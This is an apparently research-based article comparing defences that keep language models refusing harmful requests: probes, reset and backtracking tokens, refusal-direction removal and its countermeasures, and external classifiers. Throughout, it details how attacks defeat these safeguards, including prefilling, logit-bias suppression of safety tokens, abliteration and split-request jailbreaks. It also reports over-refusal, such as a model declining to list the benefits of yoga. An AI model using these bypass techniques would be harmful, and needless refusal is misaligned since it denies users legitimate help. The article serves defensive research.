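| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on recovery examples | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate guard model from IBM | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Lookahead | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples with openings of up to 100 tokens, so a 500-token opening is five times as long as the longest of them. The probe worked almost perfectly with openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

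The probe's 0.4% false-alarm rate on safe prompts counts only replies that the probe itself flagged. The base model already refused 14.0% of these prompts. The probe adds very little to this over-refusal, but users would still encounter it. On seven ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths and general knowledge, the probe's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 1.8%.

The near-perfect detection rates should also be read with some caution. The harmful replies used to train the probe and the harmful openings used to test it both came from a GPT model that the researchers had jailbroken, so the probe may partly recognise that model's style. However, it worked on harmful text that the tested models themselves wrote when jailbroken. With a check every 25 tokens, it cut the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. Recovery training did not help against one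 of these attacks, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. All four attacks try only to make the chat model comply, so an attack that also tried to mislead the probe might do better.

The lookahead version depends on how readily the model refuses once it starts a new turn. It was weaker on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful openings there.

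The researchers could test only the lookahead version on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that accepted prefilled replies, because they had no access to the model's activations. After a 100-token harmful opening, Claude refused less than 25% of the time. Lookahead raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500-token openings. Newer Claude models reject prefilled text, so a developer can't mount this attack on them directly. But the result suggests that even a closed commercial model could retain the ability to refuse deep into a reply and not use it.

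Fine-tuning weakened the effect of recovery training more than it weakened the probe. After only 50 updates on harmless Alpaca examples, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still flagged more than 99% of these openings after 1,000 updates, and about 90% after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning weakened Cao and colleagues' probes more, but those probes checked only the start of the reply, where there was no harmful answer to detect yet.

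### Special tokens that the provider inserts

*Any-Depth Alignment* also relies on a few special tokens. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, tokens from the assistant's opening marker gave the probe a much clearer signal than an ordinary token such as a line break. The model has to generate a refusal token, but the software inserts the marker tokens itself, so neither logit bias nor an unlucky random draw can keep them out. An attacker who prefills the reply can't displace them either, because the software adds them after the forced text.

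The lookahead version still needs the model to choose words such as "I cannot". If the software applied a developer's logit bias to the copy, the developer could suppress those words at every checkpoint. The provider therefore has to run the lookahead with its own settings. The probe avoids this problem because it reads the activations before the model turns them into logits.

The checks also take little enough time and memory to repeat. The software can reuse the computation already done for the reply, so the probe takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is. Running a separate guard model on a 10,000-token reply takes nearly 500 milliseconds and far more memory. But if the software checks every 100 tokens and sends text to the user as the model writes it, up to 100 tokens of harmful text could still get out before the next check.

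### Tokens that take text back

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train the model itself to interrupt a harmful reply by producing a reset token, which it can do at any point. The provider's software then shows the user only the part of the reply after the token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model recognise the problem.

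The first stage of training resembles training on recovery examples, except that the model learns to produce the reset token before the safe reply $s$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_\theta(\text{reset}, s \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_\theta(s \mid x)\big]$$

This stage alone had little effect, and Llama 3 8B then used the token on only 0.2% of the 1,033 harmful requests in the test. The second stage uses pairs of replies. In some pairs, the better reply begins harmfully, resets and continues safely, while the worse one stays harmful. In others, the better reply is safe throughout, while the worse one begins safely, resets and becomes harmful. After this stage, the Llama model used the token on 49.9% of the requests, and 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without the token.

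Many of these resets were probably unnecessary, since the model without the token gave unsafe replies to only about one request in 20. The training may instead have made harmful openings more common, a concern Xhonneux and colleagues raise because some of the preferred replies contain such an opening. If somebody later suppressed the token, the software would leave these openings in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks. The table shows attack success rates with and without the reset token, and how often the Llama model used the token.

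| Attack | Gemma 2 2B, without | Gemma 2 2B, with | Llama 3 8B, without | Llama 3 8B, with | Llama replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised string | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| String that also suppresses the token | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Long rewritten prompts | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

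The third attack searches for a string that produces a harmful answer while keeping the reset token unlikely at every position, because otherwise the model could reset later in the answer. It used about four times the usual computing time but did only slightly better than the ordinary optimised string on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma. Checking at every position made the token much harder to suppress for an attacker who can only write requests.

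The last row shows a different kind of failure, in which the model deletes one harmful answer and writes another. Llama reset in 84.5% of its replies to the long rewritten prompts, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded. Since only 15.5% of the replies had no reset, at least 21.5% of all the attacks must have succeeded after a reset. A provider could prevent this by sending a fixed refusal whenever the token appears, an option that Zhang and colleagues mention. That would have limited this attack's success rate to 15.5%.

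Repeated sampling also remained a problem. With ten tries per request, the Llama model gave at least one unsafe reply to 16% of requests, compared with 66% without the token. A single try gave an unsafe reply 2.8% of the time, so ten independent tries would have produced at least one unsafe reply for about 25% of requests if all requests were equally risky. The observed 16% suggests that some requests were much easier to exploit than others.

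### Deleting only the harmful part

Resetting is wasteful when a long and useful reply contains one harmful sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to mark the harmful passage, repeat it and write a replacement. Each safety policy has its own pair of special tokens, so an operator can use logit bias to make one kind of correction less common. For example, this could let a medical researcher see health information that the model would normally replace.

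On Gemma 2 9B, forced openings from HEx-PHI led to harmful continuations 61.0% of the time with ordinary instruction training and 5.7% with BSAFE. In a smaller test of 100 replies that turned toxic partway through, the rate was 45% with a resetting method and 9% with BSAFE. The researchers designed that test for their own method, so it may exaggerate the difference.

In a later version, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), the model writes one token for the type of harm and another for the number of tokens to delete, instead of repeating the harmful passage. The provider's software keeps a short buffer and removes that many tokens before they reach the user. If the model chooses too small a number, part of the harmful passage will remain.

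The model first learns from about 300,000 examples with inserted harmful passages. It then trains on its own replies, which a second language model scores. A reply earns 1 point if it is harmless, or if it is harmful but the model corrects it well. An uncorrected harmful reply loses 1 point, and an unnecessary correction loses 0.5. Because the model earns the same reward for avoiding harmful text as for writing it and then deleting it, the reward does little to discourage the model from writing it.

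### What happens when the token is suppressed

Two of these teams measured how safe their models were without the token. Zhang and colleagues applied a logit bias of −20 to the reset token, and Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens completely. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer without any further attack.

| Method | Comparison model without the method | Token available | Token suppressed |
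|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token, Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | About 3% |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | 24% | 1% | 18% |

The figure of about 3% comes from the statement that the bias made the model twice as unsafe. In the second experiment, suppressing the tokens removed about three quarters of the improvement. When Sel and colleagues blocked the tokens only in the middle of a reply, the rate rose to 7%. Both models were still somewhat safer than the comparison model, so they had some protection besides the token, but the backtracking model depended heavily on it.

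Suppressing the reset token could do more damage during a prefilling attack. The Llama model trained with the token produced it in 98.9% of prefilled replies, and a similar model without the token gave harmful answers to 85.0% of the same attacks. Neither team combined prefilling with a blocked token, so the success rate of the combined attack is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues rule out this combination by assuming that an attacker can't put a bias on the reset token, and *BSAFE* makes the same assumption about its tokens. The assumption is reasonable for a hosted service that reserves these tokens. But operators have a reason to want control over the bias, because without one the first useful word on the safety tests arrived about a second later. A bias of −5 removed most of that delay with little loss of safety.

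Suppressing the backtracking tokens through the wording of a request is much harder than with a logit bias, because the wording has to keep them unlikely throughout the answer, while a single bias applies at every position. When attackers optimised their strings to suppress these tokens too, the success rate against Sel and colleagues' newer method stayed at 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. Checking repeatedly therefore protects against an attacker who controls the request, but hardly at all against one who controls the token's logit.

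### Guarding later positions during fine-tuning

If the token can appear anywhere, a provider can also use it to choose which positions to protect during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' constraint mainly protects the first five positions of each reply, while Sel and colleagues protect every position where the original BSAFE model would be likely to produce a backtracking token.

Let $V$ be the set of backtracking tokens and $q_t$ their total probability under the original model at position $t$. The training error at that position is

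$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} -\sum_{v \in V} P_0(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{if } q_t > 0.01 \\ -\ln P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At positions where the original model gives the backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1%, training preserves those tokens' probabilities and ignores the next word in the customer's example. At all other positions, the model learns from the customer's example as usual.

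They fine-tuned the Gemma 2 9B model on 100 harmful examples with each method and tested it on HEx-PHI:

| Protection during fine-tuning | Attack success, no forced opening | Attack success, forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| First few positions | 5.3% | 80.3% |
| Positions where the original model would backtrack | 3.3% | 7.7% |

Protecting the beginning was almost enough when the model generated its own opening, but it mostly failed once an attacker forced a harmful one. With the second method, the success rate after a forced opening was only two percentage points higher than before fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence for checking later positions than the red flag comparison under prefilling, because the fine-tuned model had to stop harmful text that had already begun.

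The method can protect only the positions where the original model detects harm. If the original model does not detect the harm in an example, the new model learns to reproduce that harm from the customer's data.

### When the token is absent

The designs differ in who reads the token, how often a check takes place and what happens if the token doesn't appear.

| Design | Who reads the token | How often | If the token is absent |
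|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | The model, and software that applies a threshold | Once, at the start | The model continues from whatever is in its place |
| Red flag token (Xhonneux and colleagues) | The provider's software, from the token's probability | At every position | The text goes through if the probability stays low |
| Lookahead (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | The model, which then writes up to 20 tokens | At intervals, such as every 100 tokens | The check has not run, and the provider can tell |
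| Probe (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | A small classifier, from the activations | At intervals, such as every 25 tokens | The check has not run, and the provider can tell |
| Reset token (Zhang and colleagues) | The model and the provider's software | The model can produce it at any position | The harmful text stays |
| Backtracking tokens (Sel and colleagues) | The model and the provider's software | The model can produce them at any position | The harmful text stays |

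Reset and backtracking tokens are fail-open because most good replies contain neither, so the software has to let text through when they are missing. It can't distinguish harmless text from text where somebody suppressed the token. In a fail-closed version, the model would have to produce a positive sign at intervals, such as a token meaning "still safe", and the software would hold back each passage until that sign arrived.

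A red flag token is somewhat better in this respect, because the software should get a probability at every position and can stop the reply if one is missing. But a low probability caused by a logit bias looks the same as a low probability on harmless text.

*Any-Depth Alignment* is the easiest of these methods to make fail-closed. The software can track when it has inserted the tokens and whether the probe has returned a score, so it can hold each passage until the score arrives. This delays each passage slightly.

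None of these methods protects a downloaded model. Even if the model produces a reset or backtracking token, the person running it can read the harmful passage that came before the token, because no provider deletes it.

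## Whether a second safeguard remains when the first is removed

Repeated checks give the same safeguard more chances to work, but they don't add a different one. Premise 3 of the case against safety tokens was that nothing else intervenes when the token fails. Testing that premise requires looking for a different safeguard, either inside the model or in a separate program that reads the conversation. A second safeguard doesn't help if the same change disables both.

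### One direction inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusals in the model's activations. The activation at one layer and position is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two average points:

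$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at one of the template tokens that follow the request. Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate direction. The refusal direction is the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

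To remove it, they scale $r$ to length 1, written $\hat{r}$, and subtract each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} h)$$

In a two-dimensional example with $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the component of $h$ along $\hat{r}$ is 3, and removing it leaves $(0, 4)$. The model loses only what it encoded along that direction.

Removing the refusal direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 open chat models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction increased refusals, and Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. Coalson and Hong repeated the removal on four models. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 2.5% to 92.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 1.5% to 60.0% on Gemma 2 9B.

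The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, sometimes still reduced harmful answers after a model's refusal direction was removed. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it. The system prompt made no such difference for Qwen 7B. But removing the direction requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access can also delete the system prompt.

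None of these models has a refusal token. Their refusals can run to hundreds of ordinary words, yet one internal change disables most of these refusals, so premise 3 can be true of a model without an explicit token. Adding a refusal token may not help, because the model computes the token's logit from the same activations. Removing the direction would probably make the token less likely and weaken the ordinary refusal that serves as its backup.

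### Longer and deeper refusals

Training on recovery examples teaches a model to refuse at many positions in a reply, but these refusals may not back each other up, because the model can apparently rely on the same refusal direction at every position. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this training on Llama 3 8B in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. It cut the success rate of prefilling from 86.8% to 3.0%, but removing the refusal direction still succeeded 77.7% of the time.

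In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) got a much better result by changing what a refusal contains. ("Abliteration" means removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.) They suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce a concentrated internal signal that is easy to find, so they trained three small models on refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then give an ethical reason. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused.

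| Model | Ordinary refusals | Direction removed | Extended refusals | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Some of the remaining safety may come from damage to the model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *INSEP* that harm scores count garbled and off-topic replies as safe. After the removal, the smallest extended-refusal model predicted ordinary text much less well, and about 11% of the Llama model's replies were no longer coherent. But most replies were still coherent, so damage can't explain most of the difference.

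The results for recovery training also conflict. When Coalson and Hong removed the difference-in-means direction from their own recovery-trained Llama 3 8B, the model gave harmful answers 2.0% of the time, compared with the 77.7% that Xie and colleagues measured. The two teams used different training data and test prompts. Spreading a refusal over more words can therefore create some redundancy, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the only way to check a given model is to remove the direction.

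Finding several refusal features in a model also doesn't show that it has a second safeguard. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that multiple refusal components remain after one direction is removed, but in ordinary models what remains is usually too weak to produce a refusal by itself, as the jump to 92.0% on Llama 3 shows.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may still represent a request as harmful after it has lost the tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. At the request's last token, activations group by whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the template they group by whether the model will refuse.

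Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two differ. The researchers therefore added a question after the request about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is hard to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, and the researchers accept in an online discussion of the work that the refusal direction may simply make refusal words more likely. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence that the directions differ, since a general push towards refusing would not produce it.

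Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal mostly intact. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. This fits what Cao and colleagues found at the same position after harmless fine-tuning.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals under three attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B:

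| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | During the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Repeatedly rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

In the rewriting attack, the model complied even though its refusal signal was present, so the refusal direction can't be the only thing that determines the outcome. In all three cases, the harmfulness signal was present once the model had begun to write the harmful answer, but it came too late to change the reply. The model therefore has the information for a second safeguard, but ordinary training doesn't connect it to a refusal.

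HARC trains this connection. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations line up with the two directions. For a harmful request, the training error includes

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which reaches zero only when both signals are at least as strong as the margin $m$. A similar term applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

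Chua and colleagues assume an attacker who can only write prompts. Linking the two signals might backfire against someone who has the weights. After training, the signals' directions were more similar in the layers that HARC targets, so removing one would also remove more of the other. Such a link lets either signal trigger a refusal, but it can also make both fail from the same cause.

### Training a model to refuse without its old refusal directions

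Coalson and Hong set out to create refusal mechanisms that don't depend on one another. Their method, Fail-Closed Alignment, repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it by optimisation.
2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds and remove all of them from the model's activations.
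3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in this condition, so that it has to find another way to refuse.

If $Q_k$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions, step 2 replaces every activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

This is the earlier projection extended to $k$ directions. The training uses 5,000 harmful prompts, which the original model answered with refusals, and 4,700 harmless ones. On the harmless prompts, nothing is removed, and a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. (Llama 2 7B was an exception. It already refused too many harmless prompts, so it learned from better example replies instead.)

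They tested five models against six attacks that rely on the wording of the request. The other defences were recovery training, two methods that train against disturbances in the model's internal representations (CAT and LAT), and Xie and colleagues' DeepRefusal. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model | No added defence | Recovery training | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-Closed Alignment |
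|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Average | 28.4% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The 0.44-percentage-point lead over LAT is not statistically significant (p = 0.051), and LAT did better on two of the five models. An attack that reverses the order of the words in a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, where LAT and DeepRefusal stopped it completely.

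The advantage over LAT is clearer on harmless requests. Averaged over the five models, those trained with Fail-Closed Alignment answered 79.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 61.2% for those trained with LAT. Both answered fewer than the original models, which answered 92.4%. Fail-Closed Alignment's training data included other XSTest prompts, which probably helped its score.

### How many of the ten directions work

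Average attack success doesn't show whether a model has several independent ways to refuse. To test for them, Coalson and Hong removed the ten learned directions from the finished Llama 3 8B model, one after another. The rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1% with all ten removed. In a comparison variant, each training round removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on older ones. Removing that variant's ten directions raised the rate from 0% to 97%.

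The variant had also learned several directions that could cause refusals. When the researchers added its ten directions to harmless requests one at a time, five reduced the share of requests answered to below 80%. The full method also had five such directions. Only the removal test showed a difference between the two models, so features that can each trigger a refusal are not necessarily backups for one another.

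However, directions six to ten showed almost no activation on harmful prompts, so the ten directions don't amount to ten safeguards. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in a way that no single direction captures. This might explain why it still refused after all ten were removed, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

The other five directions do not fail independently either. Every attack measured weakened all five, by 10% to 58%. An optimised string lowered each by 10% to 15%, while two other attacks cut the first two by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%. The model kept refusing because no attack weakened all of them enough.

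An attacker with the weights also isn't limited to the directions found during training. When Coalson and Hong used optimisation to search the finished Llama 3 model for a new direction, removing it raised harmful answers to 17.0%, compared with 93.0% for the original model. The 1% figure shows that the model no longer depends on its old directions, but 17.0% is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

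All of these models answer without reasoning first. Coalson and Hong note that reasoning models may refuse through different internal mechanisms, so the method may not transfer to them directly.

### Redundancy is not default denial

Coalson and Hong call a model "fail-closed" if it keeps refusing when part of its refusal mechanism fails. This is redundancy, which is not what security engineers mean by the term. It doesn't protect a model whose whole refusal mechanism fails, just as an aircraft that can fly on one of its two engines will still come down if both stop.

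If an attack suppressed all of the model's refusal mechanisms, the model would answer. The method therefore counters premise 3 but not premise 4. A model that was fail-closed in the engineering sense would refuse unless it found positive evidence that a request was harmless, much as a provider's software can withhold a reply until it finds a valid respond token. This would stop some attacks that redundancy does not, but the model would also refuse harmless requests whenever that evidence was missing.

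### DeepRefusal and the two weak points

DeepRefusal computes one refusal direction before training and removes it at random during training, with a probability of 50% for each layer and again for each token position. The model has to produce a refusal with the direction missing from some of its activations. The training also includes recovery examples. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 3 8B:

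| Training | Prefilling succeeds | Removing the direction succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each part protected against one attack and did little against the other. A model's dependence on its opening words and its dependence on one internal direction are separate weaknesses, so fixing one doesn't show that the other is gone. Fail-Closed Alignment fits this pattern, since it doesn't train on forced openings. Prefilling still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on its Llama 3 8B model, but 5.5% of the time or less on three of the other four.

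DeepRefusal's results vary a lot between models. Disguising requests as code succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama 3 but 73.5% on Mistral 7B. Removing the direction still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Coalson and Hong found the reverse pattern for direction removal, which succeeded 1.0% of the time on Llama 2 and 16.0% on Llama 3. This disagreement suggests that neither team's figure reliably estimates how well the method resists direction removal in general.

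DeepRefusal also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On Granite 4.1 8B, a newer IBM model, its average attack success rate was 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for Fail-Closed Alignment. But the model trained with DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the safe XSTest prompts, while the one trained with Fail-Closed Alignment answered all of them.

Brugere and colleagues criticise defences that harden a model against one estimated direction, because an attacker can estimate another from different prompts, layers or positions. INSEP tries to make every such estimate less useful. For each layer, it measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction:

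$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harm}} - \bar{p}_{\text{safe}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harm}}) + \operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{safe}})}$$

Here $p$ is a request's component along the direction, and the bars denote averages. Training lowers $d$ while preserving the model's existing refusals and answers, so the refusals have to come from something the direction doesn't capture. Across eight models and five attacks, INSEP scored higher than six other defences on a combined measure of safety and quality. INSEP makes the existing safeguard harder to locate, which helps against this attack, but it doesn't add another safeguard.

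### Classifiers outside the model

A provider can also run a separate program, such as the guard model Llama Guard, to read the conversation and block harmful exchanges. An attack on the chat model's token, weights or activations doesn't change that program's weights. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Llama Guard 4, a version with 12 billion parameters, blocked 91% to 95% of replies with a 500-token harmful opening, depending on the dataset. The guard also wrongly flagged 13.2% of replies on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and 6.7% on a set of programming tasks.

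Anthropic has published more detailed results for classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it corresponds to about 19 extra refusals.

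*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both the input and output classifiers. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, so the input classifier didn't block it. Others had the model describe dangerous materials in innocent terms, which seemed harmless to the output classifier because it couldn't read the request. Each classifier had only half of the evidence, and one attack could exploit both gaps. These attacks also made the model less capable, so a second safeguard can make an attack less useful even when it doesn't stop it. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

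The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the input. Paid testers tried to break each system. A single attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
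| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

These counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the original system, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The trend is encouraging, but the last three systems are too close to rank. Testers also found no universal jailbreak (one that drew detailed answers to all the questions) for either the final system or the two-classifier sequence, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one for the two-classifier sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

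The savings in compute are clearer. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the original pair. The final system begins with a linear probe on activations that Claude has already computed. It adds about 1% to the compute and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, that is about 50 refusals, compared with about 380 extra refusals at the original rate.

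### When two checks fail together

Two checks may fail together only some of the time. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful replies, and a reply gets through only if both miss it. Let $c$ be the probability that something makes both checks miss at once, and let $q$ be the probability that a check misses for its own reasons when that hasn't happened. Then

$$P(\text{one check misses}) = c + (1-c)\,q \qquad P(\text{both miss}) = c + (1-c)\,q^2$$

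If each check misses 5% in total and half of those misses have a shared cause, $c$ is 2.5% and $q$ is about 2.56%.

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Both checks miss | Second check misses, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 5% |
| Half | 2.6% | 51% |
| All | 5% | 100% |

The last column is the chance that no other safeguard intervenes once the token has failed. When half the misses are shared, a filter that misses 5% in ordinary testing misses about half of the replies the token has already missed. Improving the filter in general may not help much. Even if it made no mistakes of its own, the combined miss rate would fall only from 2.6% to 2.5%, because the shared cause would remain.

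The same prompt wording can cause both safeguards to fail. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that Llama Guard 3, which runs separately from the chat model, was right on only 17.8% of prompts that use persuasion to get a harmful answer, while a classifier based on the harmfulness signal inside the chat model Qwen2 was right on 75%. A separate check is therefore not always the better second safeguard.

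A check inside the model and the reply can fail together for a different reason, because both depend on the same activations. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. But the attack that disguised requests as code weakened both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal before the reply began. Combining an internal check with an external one is a reasonable response, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier picked up different signs of harm.

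The way a provider connects two checks matters as much as their independence. In Anthropic's final system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes on only those it flags, about 5.5% according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. The external classifier never runs on the rest. If two checks in such a sequence each missed 5% of harmful exchanges independently, and both had to flag an exchange to block it, the system would miss

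$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 = 9.75\%$$

That is 39 times the rate for two checks that can each block a reply alone. Running the checks in sequence saves computing time and reduces false alarms, but any exchange the probe misses gets through. Anthropic can offset this by setting the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers another check. The model's own refusals remain a separate layer because they don't need a classifier's agreement.

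A filter on the model's replies counts as a second safeguard only if it runs whether the reply opens with a refuse token or a respond token. If the provider skips the filter on replies that open with the respond token to save money, an attacker who forges that token disables the filter as well. If the filter always runs, the provider can measure how often the two safeguards fail together by collecting harmful replies that got past the token and counting how many the filter also misses. Using only random failures from ordinary traffic would give too low a figure, because attackers look for wording that defeats both.
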